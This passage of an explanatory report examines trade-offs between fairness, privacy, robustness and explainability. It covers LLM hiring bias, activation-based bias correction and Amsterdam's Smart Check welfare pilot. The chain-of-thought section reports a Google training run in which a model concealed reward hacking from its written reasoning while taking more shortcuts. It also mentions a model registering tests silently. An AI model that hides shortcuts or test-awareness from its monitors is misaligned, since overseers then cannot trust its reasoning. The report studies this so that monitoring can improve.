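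Privacy and robustness can also conflict with each other. According to Xu and Chen, the noise added in private training makes a model learn irrelevant features that make it easier to fool, although Cresswell notes that the experimental evidence is divided. Robustness safeguards can also weaken privacy. A 2019 study that Cresswell cites tested six common defences against adversarial examples and found that all of them made membership attacks more successful.

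Cresswell uses an invented company, SiloBank, to show how such side effects get missed. Separate teams approve a new credit card model for fairness, robustness and explainability. The privacy team then asks for better protection, and the developers retrain the model with DP-SGD. Nobody repeats the fairness check, and the bank starts refusing financially secure women. Cresswell recommends testing every relevant property after each change.

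Cresswell also considers the objection that pursuing so many goals will make models too inaccurate to be useful. He replies that a bank can't use even a very accurate model if it breaks the law on fairness or privacy. He accepts a second objection, that some conflicts are unavoidable, and asks only that organisations set priorities in advance and look for side effects. Because he set out to collect harmful interactions, his survey can't show how often a typical project would encounter one.

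### Can causal knowledge resolve the conflicts?

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a single explanation for these conflicts. Each goal requires a model's behaviour to stay the same when something else changes:

| Goal | What can change without affecting the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Fairness | The person's group |
| Privacy | Whether one person's record is in the training data |
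| Robustness | The conditions, such as which hospital uses the model |
| Explainability | Irrelevant details, while relevant ones have a predictable effect |

A model often predicts past data more accurately when it uses every helpful signal, including signals that reveal a person's group or are predictive in only one hospital. Binkyte and colleagues argue that developers need a causal graph, a diagram of what affects what, to decide which of these signals to keep. The graph lets developers block only the causal paths they consider unfair, whereas a fairness method without one may suppress everything related to group membership.

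They illustrated this by predicting which of 6,000 simulated patients would return to hospital within 30 days. In their graph, age affects readmission directly and also through laboratory results and type of insurance. They treated only the route through laboratory results as legitimate. Hospitals also differ in their discharge policies, which affect readmission, and in measurement quirks, which do not.

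They compared five models, averaging the results over five runs:

| Model | Approach | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | Use every available signal | Competitive accuracy, but worst on fairness, robustness and privacy |
| Privacy only | Add noise to every input | Much less accurate, and still leaked insurance type |
| Fairness only | Drop age and penalise unequal selection rates | Fair, but less accurate and reliant on measurement quirks |
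| Partly causal | Make weaker causal assumptions and train on extra simulated hospitals | Most robust |
| Fully causal | Use only laboratory results and the hospital's identity | Best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability |

For the robustness test, the models were trained on data from two hospitals where the quirk added an average of 0 and 1.5 to a measurement, then tested on data from a hospital where it added 3. The partly causal model was also trained on data from four other simulated hospitals, which probably explains why it did best.

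The fully causal model's four wins are less impressive than they look, for reasons that Binkyte and colleagues mostly acknowledge. They measured unfairness by how much the output depended on insurance type, and privacy by how easily an attacker could guess insurance type, so ignoring that input improved both scores. They measured explainability by the share of variation in the outputs that came from legitimate inputs. The fully causal model used only legitimate inputs, so it was certain to score perfectly. Its accuracy needs another explanation, because it ignored age and insurance, which both affect readmission in the simulation. The most likely one is that only this model received the hospital's identity directly.

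Binkyte and colleagues also wrote the graph that generated the data, so their causal model could not be wrong. A lender would have to defend its graph. One analyst may say postcode affects repayment through the local job market, while another says it mainly stands in for race because housing is segregated, and the lender's records may fit both accounts. Analysts who agreed about the causes could still disagree about whether it is fair to charge people for living where jobs are scarce. Binkyte and colleagues accept that an incorrect graph can make a model ignore the wrong factors, and that some disputes are about values rather than causes.

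Their claim that causal reasoning is necessary for meeting several goals together also seems too strong. Berrada and colleagues' X-ray models combined privacy, high accuracy and no extra disparity without a causal graph. A graph also wouldn't do much for the ten members of group B in a batch of 250, because the noise would still be half the size of their combined push even if the lender knew exactly which of their details affect repayment. More records from group B would help more, but more of its members would have to hand over their personal data.

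## Do the answers change for large language models?

A large language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. An employer can give one a job advert and a pile of résumés and ask it whom to interview. An employer that needs the model's full range of abilities cannot replace it with an interpretable model, because nobody has built one that can assess a résumé, draft a letter and write computer code equally well. An employer that only wants to rank applicants could still train a smaller model for that task.

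Language models' tasks are also more open-ended than lending. A loan decision is a yes or a no, so it can be wrong in two ways, by approving someone who would default or rejecting someone who would repay. A language model may suggest a salary and write a recommendation for a job applicant, and either could be unfair even if the decision to interview that applicant was fair.

Language models can write out reasons in plain language before answering, which is a kind of transparency that a random forest can't offer. How useful this is depends on whether those reasons produced the answer.

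### Hiring gaps that simple tests missed

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested models on 111 real résumés from information technology. They changed only the names, to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant, and measured the difference in interview rates between the versions. Any consistent gap therefore had to come from the names.

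Every prompt told the model not to discriminate, using one of four instructions that ranged from a short legal reminder to a detailed account of fair hiring. The researchers averaged the results. In a simple test like those in earlier research, the gaps were close to zero.

The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all the tests, average gaps reached 12 points, and some combinations of model, context and instruction produced gaps of up to 15. Every gap favoured Black over white applicants or women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller.

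The racial gap disappeared when the prompt required the three commercial models to write out their reasoning before deciding, but it came back when the prompt also limited them to accepting only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity might explain the direction of the gap, but the gap stayed about the same size after they deleted those phrases.

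Hiding names did not solve the problem. The researchers took anonymous résumés and added membership of a college alumni network. Some résumés listed Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, and others listed Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. The models favoured applicants linked to the Black colleges. A college can also signal prestige or a field of study, so this test alone doesn't prove that the models were responding to race.

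An employer that wanted to give preference to disadvantaged groups, which some people may think is justified, would have to decide how large the preference should be and check that it was legal. Here, though, the preference appeared or disappeared depending on how the prompt was worded.

### What later audits found

A larger audit found much smaller gaps in the same direction. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of applicants for about 6,000 real entry-level jobs. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white applicants by 2.1 points and men by 1.9. Among the models released from 2024 onwards, every statistically significant gap favoured either Black applicants (by up to 3 points) or women (by up to 5.8). GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender.

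Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first reversed the bias and then moved models towards neutrality. This is only a hypothesis, because it rests on a single model from 2023. The prompt may matter more than the model's age. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a racial gap of 0.4 points in Gao and colleagues' audit, but at least 6 points when Karvonen and Marks gave it details about Meta. The audit's prompts named the firm and the job but did not describe the company's culture or ask for only the top candidates. The result for GPT-5.4-mini therefore doesn't show that the model would be neutral in a more realistic test.

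The direction of the bias can also depend on what the employer asks for, so a model could prefer women for interviews and still suggest paying them less. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate each applicant's salary. Every model's average estimate was 1% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. The versions also differed in wording, describing men as "decisive", for instance, and women as "empathetic". In a smaller test with identical descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

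All these studies compare identical résumés, so they do not show how selection rates differ among real applicants. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) examined about 10,000 real applications with names and other personal details removed. It counted applicants as selected if their score was at or above the model's median. GPT-4o selected 77% of Asian applicants, 69% of white applicants, 66% of Black applicants and 59% of Native American applicants. Dividing the lowest rate by the highest gives 0.77, just below the 0.8 threshold that US regulators use as a warning sign of discrimination.

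These gaps could reflect differences in qualifications, bias in how the models rated résumés, or both. They do not contradict the finding that models favour Black applicants when résumés are identical, because the résumés here differed. Equal treatment of identical résumés does not guarantee equal selection rates, or vice versa.

Anzenberg and colleagues work for Eightfold.ai, which sells hiring software, and they compared the language models with the company's own specialised model. The specialised model's lowest ratio of selection rates between racial groups was 0.96, and its ranking accuracy (AUC) was 85%, against 77% for the best language model. This suggests that for a narrow task, a specialised model can be more accurate and closer to equal selection rates. However, the study counted candidates as successful if they reached a stage such as an interview or a job offer. If recruiters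 saw the company's scores when choosing candidates, the comparison would favour its model. Recruiters' biases could also have affected who reached those stages.

### How to neutralise race and gender inside a model

Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the hiring gaps by changing the model's internal activity. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called an activation. Earlier research had found that a concept often corresponds to a direction, which is a pattern of increases and decreases in these numbers that makes the concept stronger.

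The method finds a direction for race as follows:

1. Run the model on short invented scenarios about decisions such as hiring and credit, in which the person's race varies. At each layer, calculate the average activation for texts about white people, *r*₊, and for texts about Black people, *r*₋.
2. Subtract *r*₋ from *r*₊. Divide each number in the result by its usual spread, so that numbers that naturally vary a lot don't dominate, and scale the whole list to length 1. The result is the race direction, *u*.
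3. Find the neutral point, *b*, halfway between the two averages along that direction: *b* = ½(*r*₊ · *u* + *r*₋ · *u*). The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding up the results, which measures how far an activation lies along *u*.
4. While the model is processing a résumé, move every activation *v* to the neutral point: *v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*.

The model makes the same correction for gender, at every token and in every layer.

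Suppose an activation has two numbers, each with a spread of 1, and averages (4, 3) for white-associated texts and (0, 0) for Black-associated ones. Dividing the difference between the averages by its length, 5, gives the race direction (0.8, 0.6). The averages lie at 5 and 0 along this direction, and the neutral point is halfway between them, at 2.5. If a word in a résumé produces the activation (5, 0), it lies at 4, which is 1.5 too far towards the white average. Subtracting 1.5 times the direction gives (3.8, −0.9), which lies at 2.5.

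Both numbers changed, although the aim was only to neutralise race. The correction can reduce general ability, perhaps because the model also uses that direction for something unrelated and loses that information too. In early trials, the researchers moved activations to zero instead of the midpoint, and the Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers.

The correction reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1, even though the directions came from invented scenarios and the tests used real résumés. It also greatly reduced the gap between Black and white colleges. Since the race direction came from separate texts, this is good evidence that the models had been inferring race from the college.

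Karvonen and Marks measured the effect on general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

| Model | Score before | Score after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 0.1 points |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 0.5 points |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 1.1 points |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 3.7 points |

Average interview rates changed by at most 1.8 points in settings that had shown no bias. The study measured how much correcting for bias reduced the models' general ability, but it didn't test whether the corrected models chose better or worse employees.

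### Does this kind of transparency serve equity?

Researchers found the hiring gaps by comparing decisions, without looking inside the models. Access to the models' internal activity then let them correct the gaps, which instructions in the prompt had failed to do. This required finding only two directions in a model's internal activity, not understanding the whole model.

This kind of transparency is for engineers, and it doesn't give a rejected applicant a reason or a way to appeal. An employer also can't use it on a commercial model without access to the model's activations. Karvonen and Marks corrected only the four models whose internal workings they could change. For GPT-4o or Claude, the developer would have to make the correction.

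Other experiments with internal corrections have had mixed results. *DSO* (2025) tested a correction of adjustable strength on models that process both images and text. At full strength, it nearly eliminated one model's reliance on stereotypes but lowered its accuracy by 16 points on questions with a clear answer. At a fifth of that strength, the model became fairer without losing accuracy. The small losses that Karvonen and Marks found may therefore not carry over to other models or methods.

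Correcting bias inside a language model can make its outputs less fair. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) examined recommendation systems built on language models. Changing the five layers most sensitive to gender reduced a measure of internal bias three- to eightfold, but could increase bias in the recommendations. The size of the effect is uncertain because some of the paper's comparisons use estimates instead of measurements.

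Conversely, *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that the internal signals that affected hiring differed between demographic groups even where the decisions did not directly show a difference. The paper used résumés from Karvonen and Marks's dataset to find an internal signal of expertise, and showed that strengthening or weakening it changed hiring rates. These experiments used different tasks and methods, so they are not direct replications, but they give developers good reason to test both decisions and internal measures after any correction.

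Karvonen and Marks's method uses one direction each for race and gender, so it covers only the categories Black and white, and male and female. It may also miss information about race that the model stores in a more complicated form. Their prompts generally left out the detailed job descriptions that real employers would include, and adding these might change the gaps again.

### Can people rely on a model's written reasoning?

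Linch (2026), in *What is neuralese and why is it bad?*, explains how models reason in writing, which is known as chain of thought. The model writes down an intermediate step, takes that text as part of its next input, and repeats this until it is ready to answer. Writing out the steps helps with hard problems. It also lets people, or a weaker model they trust more, check the reasoning. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) called chain of thought a boon for safety researchers for that reason.

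In the hiring tests, checking the models' reasoning would have missed the problem. Karvonen and Marks searched the models' explanations for words about race and gender, and also had GPT-4o review them, but found no mention of either, even where interview rates clearly differed. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which had been trained to reason at length, on 63 résumés where changing the applicant's apparent race or gender reversed the decision. None of its reasoning mentioned race or gender.

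The model's written reasons are another output and may leave out factors that affected its decision, so an omission is not necessarily deliberate. Karvonen and Marks suggest that reasoning is more informative when a model needs the written steps to reach the answer, as in difficult mathematics. Screening a résumé does not require such steps, and a model can easily produce a plausible reason to accept or reject a candidate.

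It might seem sensible to penalise a model in training whenever its reasoning mentions something unacceptable. Google saw what can go wrong in a small training run that it did not use for any released model. The training penalised "reward hacking", which means using a shortcut to get a good mark without doing the task properly, and the penalty accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from the company's safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026):

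- Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% fall was therefore a change in wording, not in behaviour. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and left 11 unmentioned. If the signs in its solutions are a reliable guide, it would take 126 by the end and leave 46 unmentioned. In a similar run where the penalty could not depend on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the change. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

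The same could happen with discrimination. If a developer penalised a model for every mention of an applicant's race, the model might stop mentioning race in its reasoning while race still affected its decisions. An auditor who saw only the reasoning would then think discrimination had fallen when it had not.

Written reasoning is also becoming less informative in some newer models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Greater ability can thus reduce transparency even if developers do nothing to discourage transparent reasoning.

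### What tools for looking inside models can do

Researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind once hoped to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into parts that people can understand. Both teams now concentrate on tools with more immediate uses. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the change at Google DeepMind. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team is focusing on work likely to help with safety now or within 18 months, such as detecting bad behaviour that a model's written reasoning does not show. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but they are not reliable enough to be its main defence.

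One promising approach translates a model's activations into ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards them when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to carry useful information. In tests, the descriptions revealed traits that a model had inferred about a user, including gender and occupation. They also helped auditors discover that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes registered that it was being tested without mentioning it.

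An employer's auditor could use such a tool to check whether a model infers gender from an anonymous résumé. But a model can represent gender without using it. To find out whether gender affected the decision, the auditor would have to change the signal and see whether the decision changed, as Karvonen and Marks did. The tool's descriptions may also be wrong, because its training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions. They need checking, as other post-hoc explanations do.

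Other tools work with smaller pieces of a model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" that reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single neurons, the basic units of a network, generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. They also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. A correction for race could have the same weakness, which is another reason to test it in unfamiliar settings.

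Some researchers are more optimistic about understanding whole models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns). Even if he is right, a large language model would still not be interpretable in the way a scorecard is, because understanding each neuron is not the same as being able to follow a decision that depends on millions of them.

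### Does cheaper computing make models less equitable?

Anzenberg and colleagues' figures show little sign of a conflict between low cost and equity in screening résumés. Llama 4-Maverick cost about $0.80 per 1,000 applications and Claude 3.5 about $21. The cheaper model was nearly as accurate, with an AUC of 76% against 77%, and its lowest ratio of selection rates between racial groups was similar, at 0.69 against 0.68. Prices and models have changed since 2025, and the study tested only résumés in one format.

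People can still pay more to use a model in some languages than in others. Providers usually charge by the token, and the software that divides text into tokens gives a single token to each sequence of letters that was common in a sample of text. If most of the sample is English, an English word may be one token, while a word in a less common language may take several.

Suppose a résumé takes 1,000 tokens in English and 2,500 in another language. At $10 per million tokens, processing it costs 1 cent in English and 2.5 cents in the other language. An employer might not notice the difference, but it would matter to a small firm or a public service that handles millions of documents in that language. The longer version also takes more computing. If the employer cuts off every application at 2,000 tokens to save money, it will lose the last fifth of the longer version and none of the English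 one. Asking for written reasoning also costs more, because the model produces more tokens, and the added cost is higher in languages that need more of them.

A developer can make a model cheaper to run by compressing it, for example by storing its parameters less precisely or deleting those that seem to matter least. This can harm smaller languages and groups if the developer judges what matters from a sample that barely includes them. The damage may not show in the overall score. If 95% of a test is in English and 5% in Swahili, and compression lowers accuracy by 1 point in English and 10 points in Swahili, the average falls by less than 1.5 points. A developer can detect such a loss by testing each language separately before and after compression, and can then keep more precision or include more Swahili in the sample, at some extra cost.

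## What happened when Amsterdam tried to achieve all three?

From 2019 to 2023, Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to help decide which welfare applications to investigate. The city chose an interpretable model, tested it for bias, consulted experts and welfare recipients, and gave journalists access to it. After a trial on real applicants, the city ended the project because it could not be sure that the model treated them fairly.

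Amsterdam was trying to avoid repeating earlier Dutch failures. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) explains that in 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, because the law behind it did not fairly balance fraud detection against privacy. In a separate scandal over childcare benefits, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, of fraud, and the national government resigned in 2021. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by three news organisations, describes how this history shaped the city's plans.

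### A model meant to reduce investigations

A caseworker in Amsterdam reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to the city's figures. The city wanted Smart Check to reduce the number of investigations, make a larger share of them justified, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and outperform the caseworkers, according to Lighthouse Reports' technical account, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city also hoped to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back (Trouw, *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer*, 2025). The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

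Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, an additive model with a readable curve for each input. It used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigations department. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, one employee would then check whether the case deserved investigation, a second would investigate it and a third would decide on the benefit.

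The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The city also consulted a research lab whose director, Sennay Ghebreab, saw a risk of label bias in the training data, which came from 3,400 past investigations.

### What welfare recipients objected to

The strongest opposition came from the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. After a presentation in late 2021 and further meetings, it advised the city in March 2022 to stop. The Municipality of Amsterdam's overview of the project lists three objections. The council considered it discriminatory to treat characteristics such as year of birth as signs of risk. It thought the city was processing too much personal data to find a small number of irregular applications; it estimated that only about 3%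 were fraudulent. It also objected to the use of algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

The city removed age and some other inputs but went ahead with the model. It had accepted the council's advice on how to build the model but rejected its advice not to use one. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because its members feared another scandal. Elected city councillors had even less influence. They learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month the city had set for its start.

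### How both groups could call the first model unfair

In 2022 the city tested its first model on recent applications. Staff re-examined the cases that the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city then compared error rates between groups and later gave Lighthouse Reports the figures for applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 53.04% | 34.58% |
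| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate (wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The base rates follow from the second and third rows. About 40% of non-Dutch applicants (17.68 / 43.88) had nothing to investigate and 60% did. For Dutch applicants, 53% had nothing to investigate and 47% did. Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries, so this sample evidently contained an unusually large share of suspicious cases.

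Smart Check flagged 44% of non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong, against 26% of Dutch applicants in the same position. But its flags were wrong more often for Dutch applicants (40%) than for non-Dutch applicants (33%), so both groups had a valid complaint. Because the base rates differed (60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch applicants), the incompatibility theorem means that no imperfect model could have removed every such complaint. Even if Smart Check had been equally precise for both groups and had found the same share of problem cases in each, its false positive rate would have been about 1.67 times as high for non-Dutch applicants, close to the actual ratio of 1.70.

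The city decided to equalise the second row, the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, because it reasoned that needless investigations harm people and groups should bear that burden equally. The gap on this measure was only 4 points, compared with 18 points for false positive rates. Equalising the city's measure would not have protected innocent applicants equally. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of each group, the false positive rate would have been about 37% for non-Dutch applicants and 28% for Dutch applicants, because a smaller share of the non-Dutch group had nothing to investigate.

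Other comparisons looked worse. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### Reweighting the training data

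The city tried to correct the bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the records cover 100 non-Western and 100 Western applicants, and investigators found problems with 60 of the first group and 40 of the second. If each of the 60 counts as 0.83 of a case and each of the 40 as 1.25, both groups contribute 50 problem cases. Counting each problem-free non-Western applicant as 1.25 and each problem-free Western applicant as 0.83 also gives 50 problem-free cases in each group. The model is then less likely to treat details typical of non-Western applicants as signs of a problem.

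In tests, this removed most of the difference between Western and non-Western applicants. The city also found the model 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, and the gap between parents and other applicants grew. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch people in the share of flags that were wrong also widened.

Lighthouse Reports compares this to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one measure will "always" increase it on another. That goes further than the theorem, which rules out equality on every measure at once but allows all the gaps to shrink together. Amsterdam's own figures can illustrate this. Suppose a better model had corrected half of the first model's mistakes of each kind in both groups:

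| Gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants | First model | With half the mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 18.5 points | 15.6 points |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 9.0 points |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 6.3 points | 1.1 points |

Reweighting adds no information about applicants, so it is less likely than better data to produce gains like these. The results for parents show a side effect of the correction Amsterdam chose, rather than an unavoidable conflict between parents and migrants.

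### The live pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model during 2023. Bias reappeared in the other direction, with the model now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports found that the model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation.

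The municipality's more favourable overview states that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The accounts may differ partly because there was no good comparison. Lighthouse Reports notes that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' first check, so the city could not compare the two methods during the pilot. According to both accounts, the deciding factor was that the city could not rule out discrimination.

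De Koning wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project in late November 2023. The city council backed him in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Why the model failed

The excess of investigations is the easiest part to explain. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, so the model learned to expect trouble far more often than it would find it among ordinary applicants. Suppose the true rate was 50% in training and 7% in the pilot, and nothing else differed. Bayes' rule then converts a score of 0.56 as follows:

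real odds = (0.56/0.44) × (0.07/0.93) ≈ 0.096

Odds of 0.096 are a probability of about 9%, so on these assumptions the city was investigating people who had a 91% chance of having nothing to investigate. A score of about 0.94 would have meant a real probability of 56%. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have solved this by raising the cut-off, though doing so would also have missed more of the problem cases.

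The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The reweighting may have corrected for a difference between groups that was much smaller, or absent, among the pilot's applicants. The training data covered only people staff had already chosen to investigate, and the reasons for choosing them may have differed between groups. A correction that balanced errors in that sample could then overshoot in the general population.

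The labels were another weak point because, as the city admitted, deciding whether a case was "investigation-worthy" involved subjective judgement. Caseworkers' prejudices could have affected the training data, and differences in how strictly staff judged flagged cases could have affected the measured error rates.

Chance may also have played a part. Suppose half of 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 40 of the 800 men. A 22% higher rate for women would mean 49 of the 800 were wrongly flagged, and chance alone would often produce a difference of nine people. If the model instead wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, chance would be a much less convincing explanation. Dividing 1,600 people by sex, nationality, age and parenthood also leaves few cases in some groups, and fewer still in combinations such as migrant mothers.

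### What openness achieved

Transparency made Smart Check's failure visible, though it did not make the system work. The list of inputs allowed the Participation Council to object to the use of year of birth. But finding the bias in the pilot required error rates for each group, which the city could have calculated for a black box too. Because the city had made fairness a condition of continuing, those results gave Groot Wassink a reason to stop. He later told councillors that he would have found it very difficult to justify continuing with an algorithm that contained "enormous bias".

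The journalists published their findings in June 2025, about a year and a half after the project ended, so their reporting did not bring it down. Their work did let outsiders check what had happened. When Lighthouse Reports requested the code and documents in January 2023, the city handed them over at once. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests that officials ran on the real data, returning only totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as the first of its kind, to the organisation's knowledge. The arrangement reduced the conflict between openness and privacy, but the journalists had to trust the city's numbers, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

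Rotterdam had done much less. It told the journalists that it had never run code to check whether its fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Lighthouse Reports spent two years trying to get the data, model and code, and found that few of the people under investigation knew a system had scored them. Rotterdam eventually agreed to share only the skeleton of the algorithm, but released the training data by accident, according to Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023). The investigation then found bias against women, parents and non-native Dutch speakers. Both cities had trained their models on people already selected for investigation. Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico’s AI deel 2* reports that Rotterdam's auditors criticised this flaw. Amsterdam's tests revealed the consequences during a short pilot, whereas Rotterdam had put its model into regular use without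 such tests.

### How much one case can prove

Smart Check shows that an interpretable model, expert advice and a bias correction are not enough to make a system trustworthy. The model was unreliable, because its test results did not carry over to new applicants. The case does not prove that the goals conflict, because the cut-off was badly chosen and the model could probably have done much better on some goals without doing worse on others. The pilot also cannot show how much accuracy or efficiency was lost by using an interpretable model, because it compared Smart Check with caseworkers, not with a black box.

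The Amsterdam case also cannot show how often such projects fail. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that independent evaluations of public-sector systems in use are still scarce. The available cases may also be unrepresentative. Amsterdam was open partly because it was confident in its model, and an agency that doubts its system has less reason to invite journalists in.

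People involved in the project drew different conclusions. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had opposed it before the pilot. He argued that reweighting by nationality could put migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, at a disadvantage that would be hard to detect. More fundamentally, he objected to judging people by data about others' past behaviour, which better engineering would not change. He suggested looking instead for people who are entitled to benefits but do not claim them.

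Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, was troubled that the city went back to caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than humans. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council said the council had always considered the old process discriminatory. Ending the pilot spared applicants a model that might have been unfair, but it did nothing about the caseworkers' biases. By June 2025 the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on them.

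### Dutch practice since the pilot

Amsterdam has given up using AI to assess welfare applicants, according to Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, but it has not given up algorithms in general. The month before the pilot ended, the city executive replied to its auditors in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023). The executive called a ban undesirable, argued that well-designed algorithms can reduce bias, and promised that high-risk algorithms would in future need its approval. For a later project on recognising objects in camera images, the city set up a citizen panel that takes part throughout development (Municipality of Amsterdam, *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*).

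Dutch municipalities increasingly use algorithms, according to *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten* (Bagchi, 2025), a study of data protection in the ten largest municipalities. Nearly thirty organisations, including public agencies, universities and campaign groups, have written a guideline on using fairness methods in profiling algorithms, but it is not binding.

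One of the contributors, the computer scientist Hilde Weerts, also examined these methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article on her university's news site, Cursor, reports her conclusion that they can measure a difference between groups but cannot determine whether it is justified. She thinks profiling could be acceptable in some cases if done properly, but that it may not be worth the money. Amnesty International wants a complete ban on risk profiling by government and in June 2026 asked agencies to stop immediately. Reporting on that demand in *Amnesty International*, van Trigt (2026) noted that there is strikingly little evidence that such systems work.

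## How should the choice be made when the goals conflict?

Amsterdam's officials stopped their welfare pilot because they could not rule out discrimination, and went back to caseworkers whose decisions the city had already found to be biased. With more data, they could have measured how accurate and how biased each method was, but they would still have had to decide how much unfairness a gain in accuracy would justify and whether applicants deserved an explanation regardless of the results. Philosophers, statisticians and lawmakers disagree about how to answer such questions.

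### Weighing the consequences

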